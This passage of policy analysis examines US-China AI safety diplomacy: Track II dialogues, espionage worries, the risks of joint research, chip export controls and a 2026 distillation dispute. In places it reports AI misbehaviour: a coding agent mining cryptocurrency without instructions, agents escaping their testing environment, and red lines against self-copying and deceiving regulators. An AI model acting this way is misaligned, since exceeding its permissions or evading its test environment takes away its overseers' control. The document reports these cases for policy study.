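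The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists more than foreign policy experts. They have been held five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission, helping develop weapons and deceiving regulators. One convener, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if nobody acted, so concern in China about runaway AI extended beyond junior engineers at a time when officials in Geneva were calling that concern academic.

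Between 2022 and May 2024, Chinese and Western participants held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI. One group met in Thailand at about the time of the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), drawing on participants' accounts, described the group's exchange as deeper than the one in Geneva. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, which covered chips and AI and ended with recommendations to both governments.

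Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which dialogues might make progress. They went line by line through 44 Chinese and American government and company documents, tagged each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, and judged how far the two sides overlapped. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need for users to know more about the systems they use. However, there were about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the American side relied heavily on an executive order that Trump has since revoked. Governments that use similar language may also have different priorities.

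### From the meeting room to the government

In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gave an example of how a government can use Track II. Military contacts between the United States and China broke down in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the contacts might resume, at what level and on which subjects. They then took the ideas into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to restore the contacts.

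Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told KPBS that the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons was possible only because experts had discussed it quietly for years. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also credits Track II statements with informing later official negotiations. Neither account traces a specific idea from an expert meeting to the pledge. Sullivan, who negotiated the pledge, remembers a year of official persuasion that began at Woodside. Both versions could be true if the experts had made the idea familiar in Beijing before Washington proposed it, but people who attend such meetings are likely to overestimate their influence.

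Chinese experts in these talks have close ties to their government. Xue Lan, who signed two of the first three statements from the scientists' dialogues, advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, led the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. In the United States, Li writes, the people who attend these talks and the people who brief Congress on AI mostly move in separate professional circles, and there is no process for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the American standards agency. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration takes less interest in the talks than earlier administrations did. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue, said such meetings could help prepare for official talks but couldn't replace them.

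The Chinese experts are useful to talk to because they can pass what they hear to China's top leaders, which is also why American security officials distrust them.

### The allegation of spying

In September 2026 Hindustan Times reported that American officials were sceptical of Track II talks on AI and alleged that China sends spies to them. The article does not name any official, meeting or suspected spy, or describe any loss of secrets.

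The public evidence concerns Chinese intelligence in general. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cites testimony by Bill Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, that China collects much of its intelligence through engineers, businesspeople, academics and students, who often don't know they are helping its intelligence services. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* reports a warning from the United States and its closest intelligence partners that Chinese officers use sites such as LinkedIn to approach people with access to secrets, including academics. A service that works in these ways is unlikely to overlook a conference of AI experts. This makes the allegation plausible but doesn't confirm it, and a fake job offer may be an easier way to reach the same people.

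It is also hard to say who counts as a spy at a meeting whose purpose is to inform governments. Chinese and American participants presumably both report what they hear. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) mentions a Chinese government research centre that has joined Track II talks on the digital economy and also offers testing services to the military industry. An American counterintelligence officer would reasonably take note of that, but a link to a government or an army does not show that a participant came to steal anything. On the American side, Shanahan was a general, and some of the scientists who toured China's nuclear test site had intelligence links.

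The harm such talks could do depends on who takes part. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that participants in Track II talks on advanced AI might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or unintentionally reveal how capable their country's systems already are. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) listed what China might want to steal, including chips, the files that contain trained models, and algorithms or tacit knowledge for training. A seminar wouldn't give anyone a copy of a trained model, but experts can pass on tacit knowledge in conversation, for instance by mentioning that an approach didn't work. Scientists who train large models have far more of this knowledge than former diplomats do, so the scientific dialogues probably carry more of this risk than the foreign policy ones.

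Organisers have answered general scepticism about Track II more directly than the charge of spying. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who has spent seven years in the dialogue with Tsinghua, told a Brookings podcast that it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. In his view, outsiders can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown, and can give the work time that busy officials don't have. Li goes further, saying Washington should treat the talks as a source of intelligence on Chinese thinking, much as the former officials Chow interviewed treat official talks. These are reasons the talks can be worth holding even if the other side reports every word, but they don't address the possibility that a participant might befriend an American researcher and ask for more later.

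Private organisers could copy some of the precautions that the American weapons laboratories took in the 1990s, such as questioning scientists after each trip. But if they did so too thoroughly, they would lose the candour that makes unofficial talks worth attending. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS that people speak more openly in such talks because they don't have to reach a public consensus.

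### Britain invites China

Britain argued publicly about the same problem in 2023, when it invited China to a government summit at Bletchley Park on the dangers of advanced AI. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, saying that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak argued that no serious strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China attended that November and joined the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries in a declaration on the risk of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

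Singer and colleagues think that the summit influenced events inside China. At the summit, the American and British governments announced the first state AI safety institutes, and well-connected Chinese experts began to want one of their own. In February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Britain also appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead an international scientific assessment of AI's risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a contributor from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. AI Safety China found that one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks cited the assessment in May 2026 when it argued that managing AI's risks had become a global problem.

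Opponents of the invitation could point out that the Chinese association mostly represents China abroad. When Singer and colleagues described it in 2025, it had no evident staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its Chinese name put development before safety. Beijing may have wanted a say in international talks more than it wanted safer models. Chinese scientists had also been worrying about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, so Bletchley did not introduce the concern, though it probably helped those who already held it. There is no public evidence that Britain lost anything by inviting China, and the final declaration contained no secrets.

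### Four ways joint research can backfire

Talks about risk can stay general, but research has to deal with particular techniques. Bucknall and colleagues set out four ways in which joint work on AI safety could harm a country that takes part:

- **It could advance the global frontier.** Research meant to make models safer may make the most capable models more capable still. That is a cost for a country that wanted the gain for itself, or that thinks such models are dangerous in anyone's hands.
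- **It could help a rival more than oneself.** The leading country may see its lead shrink, either because the rival makes better use of the results or because the rival gains access to people and equipment.
- **It could expose other sensitive information.** To study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, researchers need to know how the grid works and where it is weak.
- **It could give a partner openings for harm.** A partner might hide a back door in shared software or misuse computers that the project provides.

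They then judged how serious each risk would be in four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means technical methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is shared computers and software, and evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

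| | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival more | Exposes secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

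Protocols do best because people who write a standard together mostly write down what they already know. But governments and companies have long tried to shape international standards to suit themselves. China, for instance, has promoted telecommunications standards that favour its own companies, then applied them to foreign companies operating in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse by Chinese actors the exception. A country can also refuse a standard more easily than it can take back a secret.

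Verification suits joint research because checking a claim can reveal much less than an open-ended search. Suppose a company says it trained a model on a certain set of data. If the method can only confirm or refute that claim, an inspector learns only whether something the company chose to disclose is true, whereas a method for discovering what data went into a model could reveal trade secrets. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. It is harder to limit what is revealed when verification involves hardware. Engineers may need to know a lot about a chip to build a tamper-proof monitor for it, and an inspector in a data centre will see its security arrangements whether or not the agreement concerns them.

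Evaluation methods can help developers improve their models, even though taking a test doesn't itself improve a model. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use are useful to everyone. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" markedly improved its answers, and developers later built that instruction into some products. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants the ability a way to measure progress towards it.

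These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a low score means only that cooperation would do little harm. They also had some stake in the answer. Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the scientists' dialogues, and participants at the Venice dialogue had proposed joint work on verification. But they explain their reasoning for each rating, and the order seems right, since a government would do better to start by agreeing on a standard than by sharing a supercomputer.

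A joint project between the American and Chinese governments would build on existing collaboration between researchers. Researchers in the two countries write more papers together than those in any other pair of countries, and since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. Most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author, but universities opened a channel to China long ago, which weakens the case for rejecting a joint government project on the ground that it would open one.

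### An incident report and a training method

A common format for incident reports might help regulators see what different cases of AI agents misbehaving have in common. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment. A regulator might file the first case under computer misuse and the second under laboratory security, and so miss the connection. With a shared format, officials in both countries could record that an agent had exceeded its permissions, how serious the result was and who noticed.

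Such a form would not make anyone's model more capable, and both governments would know everything in it before they signed. Completed reports need more care. A rival who reads that agents broke out of a secure environment also learns that they were able to, which is the unintended disclosure that Guest and Williams worry about. An attacker could use the report if it explained how the agents escaped before the developer had fixed the flaw. The governments could therefore exchange an incident's category and severity at once, and the technical details later or never. Bucknall and colleagues say that any such standard would have to specify which incidents to report, what to say about them and to whom.

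Agreeing on what counts as an "incident" might be harder than protecting secrets. China's early AI rules were mainly about politically unwelcome content, and Beijing might want to count a chatbot's remarks about the Communist Party as a safety failure. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by AI Safety China, supports mutual exchange on incident reporting but says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States alone. Even a perfect reporting form could not make a government disclose incidents, but it could make honest reports easier to compare. It might also help if the two countries set up the incident line that American officials announced in September 2026, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

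Sharing a training method is riskier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train a second model that predicts such ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions if raters mark those instructions down, and to provide clear explanations and working computer code if raters reward them. The same procedure makes the model both less dangerous and a better product, so developers who share it for safety also help their rivals build better products.

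That method has been public for years, so telling a Chinese laboratory about it today would give nothing away. Deciding whether to share a comparable new method would be harder. Suppose an American company discovered how to make AI agents keep to their instructions through a week of unsupervised work. Chinese agents that used the method would be less likely to get out of control. They would also be much more valuable to businesses and armies, which hesitate to rely on agents that stray from their instructions. Every company that adopted the method would have better agents, and China might gain more than the United States if its agents had been less reliable to begin with. None of the four areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated covers training methods of this kind, so the ratings are least helpful where sharing could do the most to prevent an accident.

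### Should a country make its rival's models safer?

Those who favour sharing argue that some accidents would spread beyond the country that caused them. If a Chinese model helped a terrorist make a virus, or escaped its developer's control and spread through the internet, Americans would be among the victims. The United States let the Soviet Union learn about nuclear locks for a similar reason. Those who favour restraint answer that the rivalry is as real as the danger. Lohn warns that technology stolen by China would strengthen its AI industry and weaken America's position in world markets, and technology given freely could have the same effect. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers are sceptical of technical cooperation because they fear it would improve abilities that have military uses. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a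 leading member of China's safety association, on an export blacklist.

As a rough test, Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The percentages are illustrative.

In a hypothetical case, an accident with a Chinese model has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year and would do the United States 100 units of harm. Sharing a safety technique that cuts the chance to 3 per cent would prevent an average of 1 unit of harm a year. The technique also makes Chinese models 2 per cent more capable, and each percentage point does the United States 0.3 units of harm a year through lost sales and military advantage. That adds up to 0.6 units, so the technique is worth sharing. If it made Chinese models 10 per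 cent more capable, the harm would be 3 units, and the United States should not share it. An official who thinks an accident is unlikely and the race is decisive will choose different numbers and share almost nothing.

The calculation does not account for people using a model more because it is safer. If Chinese companies trusted the improved model enough to use it a third more, the chance of an accident would return to 4 per cent, and the United States would have helped its rival without becoming any safer. American officials had a similar worry about giving Pakistan better nuclear locks. Bucknall and colleagues touch on this when they say that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment. The effect may be smaller than in this example, and it will vary by technique. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its operators might lead a company to use the model less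 if it found deception.

The value of sharing also depends heavily on what the rival would have found out anyway. If Chinese researchers were about to discover the technique, sharing it would give the United States only a few months of extra safety and shorten its lead by a few months. Sheehan adds that the next discovery may well come from China, whose researchers have done inventive work with far less computing power. An American government that refused on principle to share would have little basis for asking China to share that discovery.

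The argument for restraint is most convincing for tests of biological and cyber weapons, and for techniques that draw more ability out of a model. It is weakest for standards, for warnings about flaws that both countries' models share, and for methods of checking what a model or data centre is doing. Training methods that make AI agents reliable are harder to judge, because a government would have to estimate both the danger of an accident and the value of its lead, and it has no good measure of either.

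### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", which would avoid most of these decisions. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. In his view, each country should make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two should exchange limited information that helps both do this better. They might warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Where sharing technical detail is too risky, they could discuss their general approach to testing. Official talks would handle the more sensitive subjects and Track II the rest.

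The United States could learn from China's system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, which has technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. Sheehan thinks China built this system without slowing innovation dramatically. He doesn't want Americans to copy rules that serve censorship, but thinks they could study how the system works.

Sheehan's proposal requires little trust. If Chinese officials say that they take a danger "very seriously", Americans should not just take them at their word. But after several hours of discussion, the Americans can often tell whether the officials have thought about the problem and put work into it. This gives them confidence in the other side's understanding, though not in its intentions. It should also make each country less likely to assume that its rival has abandoned all caution and to use that as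 an excuse to do the same. Sheehan rules out bargaining. If Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, he says, the Americans should walk away, because a government that makes its models safer as a favour to someone else will do it badly.

Experts' understanding of a danger is weaker evidence of how their government will behave than it may appear in meetings. Soviet biologists understood plague and smallpox well, and their superiors still lied to visiting inspectors. Sheehan accepts that competence guarantees nothing, and wants governments to combine what they learn with a careful assessment of the other side's interests. That works best for dangers that each government wants to avoid whatever its rival does, such as a terrorist with a virus. It doesn't help much with a dangerous line of research that each would give up only if the other did.

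Some of this parallel work is already under way, without any treaty requiring it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments similar to those that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In November 2025 a research institute under China's industry ministry published a 58-page report on AI safety, which included its first full results from security tests of coding models, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter's index also lists a staged release of one Chinese model in September 2026 and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in October. A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* had still called Chinese efforts against catastrophic risks "zygotic", apart from the new safety association.

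However, the incentives on each track may be too weak. A company pays the whole cost of making its model safer, but if the model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would be outside the company, many of them abroad. The company will therefore tend to spend too little on safety, and a government in a hurry to win a race may not make it spend more. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold. Sheehan himself says that safety in parallel may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

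## Export controls, and the suspicion that safety is a pretext

The trade Sheehan rules out, looser chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, is known as chips for safety. The idea keeps coming back because China is short of chips, and the United States would like Chinese laboratories to test their models thoroughly and keep dangerous ones away from terrorists. But the trade also raises each side's worst suspicion about the other. The United States suspects that China talks about safety to get technology, and China suspects that the United States does so to withhold it.

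### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. A year later it added less capable chips and more kinds of equipment, and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop China buying through middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Netherlands, at American urging, keeps China from buying them. So China can't freely buy the best chips and struggles to make its own.

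The resulting gap in compute is very large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as its American rival Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 unless Huawei gets foreign memory, because AI chips need a high-speed kind that China makes in small quantities.

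Smuggling and overseas rentals also weaken the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, though the true number could be less than half that or more than double it. Some Chinese companies instead rent American chips in foreign data centres, which was mostly legal until November 2026.

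The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in compute. In the spring of 2026, McGuire estimated the model gap at eight months.

### Why Beijing raised chips, and may be raising them less

China has often made easier access to chips a condition for talking about AI at all, according to Hindustan Times, and in Geneva its delegation complained about the export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explained the Chinese reasoning in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). She asked what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced models while denying it the compute to build them.

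An adviser to the Chinese government told Hindustan Times that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the two subjects, because Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April 2026. This fits with the May summit in Beijing, after which the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) pointed out that Beijing has itself been restricting imports of American chips because it wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese suppliers, which the American controls also push them to do.

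The adviser spoke anonymously and hedged the claim with "may". American accounts of the summit also conflicted, and Fudan University quotes one in which the subject "did come up". Beijing may have stopped asking because it expected a refusal. It still objects to new restrictions, as its reaction in November showed. Perhaps most likely, China no longer wants to offer promises about safety in exchange for chips, but would still like the controls to stop expanding.

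### Who would have to pay first

Even if both governments wanted the trade, they would have trouble carrying it out. Chips work for years after delivery, and Washington would have no way to take them back if Chinese laboratories stopped testing their models the following week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold in 2026, would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing worries about going first too, because the next American president could cut off the chips after China had changed its rules.

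Selling chips in instalments would reduce both risks. So would renting them out, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant who breaks a promise. But a Chinese company that trained its models on rented American chips would depend on Washington's goodwill, which Beijing has spent years trying to escape.

Singer thinks the United States should refuse the trade in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the competition over AI unrealistic and undesirable. When news of a possible dialogue broke in May 2026, Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reported that experts disagreed over whether the dialogue required tighter or looser controls.

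### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire wants much tighter export controls, and a dialogue with China that is limited to safety and keeps chips off the agenda. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using AI, and that it will refuse any limit that would slow it down as long as it believes it can catch up. He therefore wants the United States to close the loopholes in its controls and extend its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks that if the gap were wide and growing, China would bargain for even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, since better American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating. The only alternatives McGuire sees are letting China catch up and hoping that it behaves, or waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis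 to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

The first doubt is whether tighter controls would produce such a long lead. If smuggled chips do make up a third of China's compute, stopping the smuggling would hurt Chinese developers. But a sevenfold gap in compute has so far left Chinese models only eight months behind, partly because developers short of chips learned to use them efficiently. Nobody knows how much wider the gap would have to be to add another year.

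The larger doubt is whether a country that is far behind becomes more willing to accept limits. China's record on nuclear weapons suggests the opposite, since China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is the smaller one. Hindustan Times reports that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations on issues where it thinks it is behind. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles during the Cuban crisis, and it built up to rough parity before accepting the first limits on them in 1972. McGuire cites the hotline and the partial test ban that followed the crisis within nine months, but neither stopped Moscow from building more missiles. His examples are good evidence that fear can lead rivals to set up emergency channels, but not that being behind makes a country more likely to accept limits.

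The revival of talks in 2026 partly supports his argument, although Chinese officials agreed only to talk. They became more interested after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them, which is the effect he would expect a frightening American lead to have. But their interest also grew while China's own models were improving, which his argument would not predict.

McGuire says less about why the United States would accept limits on itself once it was two years ahead, and if it would not, China would have nothing to gain from bargaining.

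### Narrow talks, or a broader deal

Singer would rather the two governments discuss dangers that neither can contain alone, starting with how to test models for them. Officials could compare ways of organising "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the flaw. They should not explain the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge of biology. American AI companies would help decide what can be shared, although Singer warns that they have interests of their own.

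Singer's proposal requires little of either side, and China's apparent willingness in May to talk without discussing chips removes one obstacle. But the proposal also leaves Washington with nothing to offer if Beijing refuses to make a major concession. The talks might help two governments that already want to test their models, but they could not persuade a reluctant government to slow down.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his co-author Werner accept in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that export controls have slowed China, but they think the controls only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI. A tenfold increase in compute yields much less than a tenfold improvement, so a rival with skilled engineers and fewer chips can stay fairly close. Because they expect both countries to have dangerous systems, Brundage and Werner want the two to agree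 on guardrails while they go on competing, and to make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking the use of compute.

Their deal would have to reassure China as well as set rules. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, they might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or build enormous data centres faster than America could with its limited power supply. Brundage and Werner therefore want the US government to make clear that it does not intend to use AI to destabilise China's government. They suggest it could show good faith by paying to fix flaws in open-source software that everyone uses.

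A supporter of the controls could answer that delaying China may be enough, since the delay would matter a great deal if the next two or three years settle who leads in AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls on the opposite assumption, as its title indicates. Part of the dispute over chips is therefore about how soon AI will surpass people, which negotiators cannot settle.

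Chip smuggling would also complicate any agreement to track compute. To declare its chips honestly, China would have to reveal hundreds of thousands it was not supposed to have, and perhaps how they arrived. Washington would have to promise not to use the declaration to shut down the suppliers, which looks politically impossible after 2026. Weapons inspectors in Iraq faced a similar problem, because the information they needed was also useful to Saddam's enemies.

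### The Chinese case that safety is a pretext

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, traces how American policy documents went from describing AI as a useful general technology to describing it as a race to win. Xiao writes that many people in China now believe American talk of security hides an intention to contain their country's development. Xiao adds that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy usually treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. This precondition cannot be a strict rule, because China made the pledges of 2015 and 2024 without much trust in Washington, and Xiao still recommends limited cooperation.

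State media make the accusation more bluntly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, a Global Times editorial described this as a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China, a theory that would fit any American decision about the pace of AI.

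Tarun Chhabra's career is better evidence. He co-led the American delegation in Geneva and later became Anthropic's head of national security. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and chip-making tools were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He said the main question for American policy was how to keep China behind for as long as possible. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it had a commercial interest in his advice. A Chinese diplomat who had sat across from him in Geneva might well conclude that shared risks had never been the Americans' only concern.

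But a pretext is a false reason that hides the real one, and the Americans have hidden very little. The Commerce Department openly justified the 2022 controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation, more than a year before the Geneva talks. The one AI promise Washington obtained from Beijing, on nuclear weapons, applied equally to both countries. American officials can sincerely fear a Chinese accident and also want China to stay behind. In practice, Beijing can't tell which motive lies behind a particular proposal.

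### American promises and American elections

Even a sincere American promise may not last. Senator Edward Markey said in The Washington Times (2023) that nothing Xi and Biden told each other would bind the next two presidents. He was arguing for legislation, but a Chinese negotiator could take this as a reason to doubt American commitments. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the ban on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of cheating. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was also a party, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. The two arms treaties allowed members to withdraw, so not all of these exits broke a promise, but they still make it risky to give up something permanent in return for an American commitment.

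Chip policy has changed even faster. The Biden administration kept tightening its limits on chips, a strategy that Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls "freeze-in-place". In April 2025 Trump banned a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By July he had agreed to allow it, and major American chip companies agreed to hand over 15 per cent of their revenue from Chinese sales, as the World Economic Forum (2025) reported. That December he approved the more powerful H200. Rhodium Group attributes the reversal on the weaker chip partly to Nvidia's lobbying and partly to China's leverage, including its control over licences for critical raw materials.

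The 15 per cent levy especially damaged the American case that the controls were for national security, because a chip that endangers security is no safer when the government takes a share of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) warned that the levy undermined the credibility of the controls.

Another rule followed a similar path. On 29 September 2025, a few weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China's commerce ministry called the move "extremely malicious" (Liu, 2025, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*). In November, after trade talks, the department suspended the rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

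Several of these reversals helped China. But Beijing has seen Washington describe a measure as essential to security and then trade it away within weeks, so it has reason to think that the controls are negotiable and that any relief it wins will be temporary.

### What pressure does to trust

The earlier game of restraint and racing shows why McGuire and Xiao can both be partly right. In that game, a government holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/3. Suppose that tighter controls reduce China's payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race. If p is the chance China gives to its rival holding back, restraint has an expected payoff of 4p and racing has one of 3p + (1 − p). The threshold therefore falls to 1/2, which means that pressure has made restraint more attractive, as McGuire expects.

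But p is China's estimate of American intentions, and pressure can lower that too. If the controls reduce p from 0.6 to 0.4, China, which was already racing, keeps racing. Whether pressure works depends on whether it lowers the trust China needs by more than it lowers the trust China has.

Suppose that a long lead makes racing worth 3 to the United States whatever China does. Washington then needs p above 3/4 to hold back, up from 2/3. But a lead might also reduce the harm to the United States of being cheated. If it raised the American payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold would return to 2/3. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that pressure on China does not by itself make the United States more willing to sign.

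In 2015 Obama threatened sanctions over commercial hacking, which China could avoid by reducing the hacking. McGuire's controls, by contrast, would stay in place however well Chinese laboratories tested their models, because he excludes chips from the bargain. Such controls might still frighten Beijing into seeking limits on American AI, but they would give it no other reason to cooperate, and they would look much like the containment it already suspects.

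### The distillation dispute of September 2026

The two governments quarrelled publicly over distillation while preparing for Xi's visit to Washington. In April, weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he also worried that distillation could strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

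On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published a much more detailed accusation against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that the companies had sent American models millions of requests since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. Moonshot alone had allegedly distilled 18 American models to build its Kimi series. The agencies said the companies spread requests over many accounts and used intermediaries to hide the requests' origin. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* noted that Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

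The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stressed that this does not mean the government directed them. The agencies also admitted that distillation has legitimate uses. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was less restrained, threatening sanctions against the companies and telling an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models.

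China's commerce ministry replied the next day, in a statement that National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translated in full. The ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It said American developers extensively distil Chinese models, which China shares openly, and accused Washington of applying a double standard. It also objected that security agencies were defending the commercial interests of private companies, including user agreements that shut out whole regions. It warned that China would retaliate if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to hold government talks on AI.

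The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. But training on a model that its developer released for others to use is different from opening thousands of false accounts to train on one whose developer forbids it, and the statement did not address the allegations of disguised access. The American position is also awkward, since American AI companies, as CyberScoop pointed out, face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. Breaking a company's terms of use may also not legally be theft.

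The dispute was connected to the chip controls from the start. Distillation lets a laboratory with little compute benefit from another's, so the controls give such laboratories more reason to use it. American officials then cite distillation as a reason for further penalties, and Chinese officials cite the penalties as proof that Washington wants a monopoly. According to the Hindustan Times, hopes for the September summit began to fade on the day the American agencies published their accusation.

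### A chip rule three days before a summit

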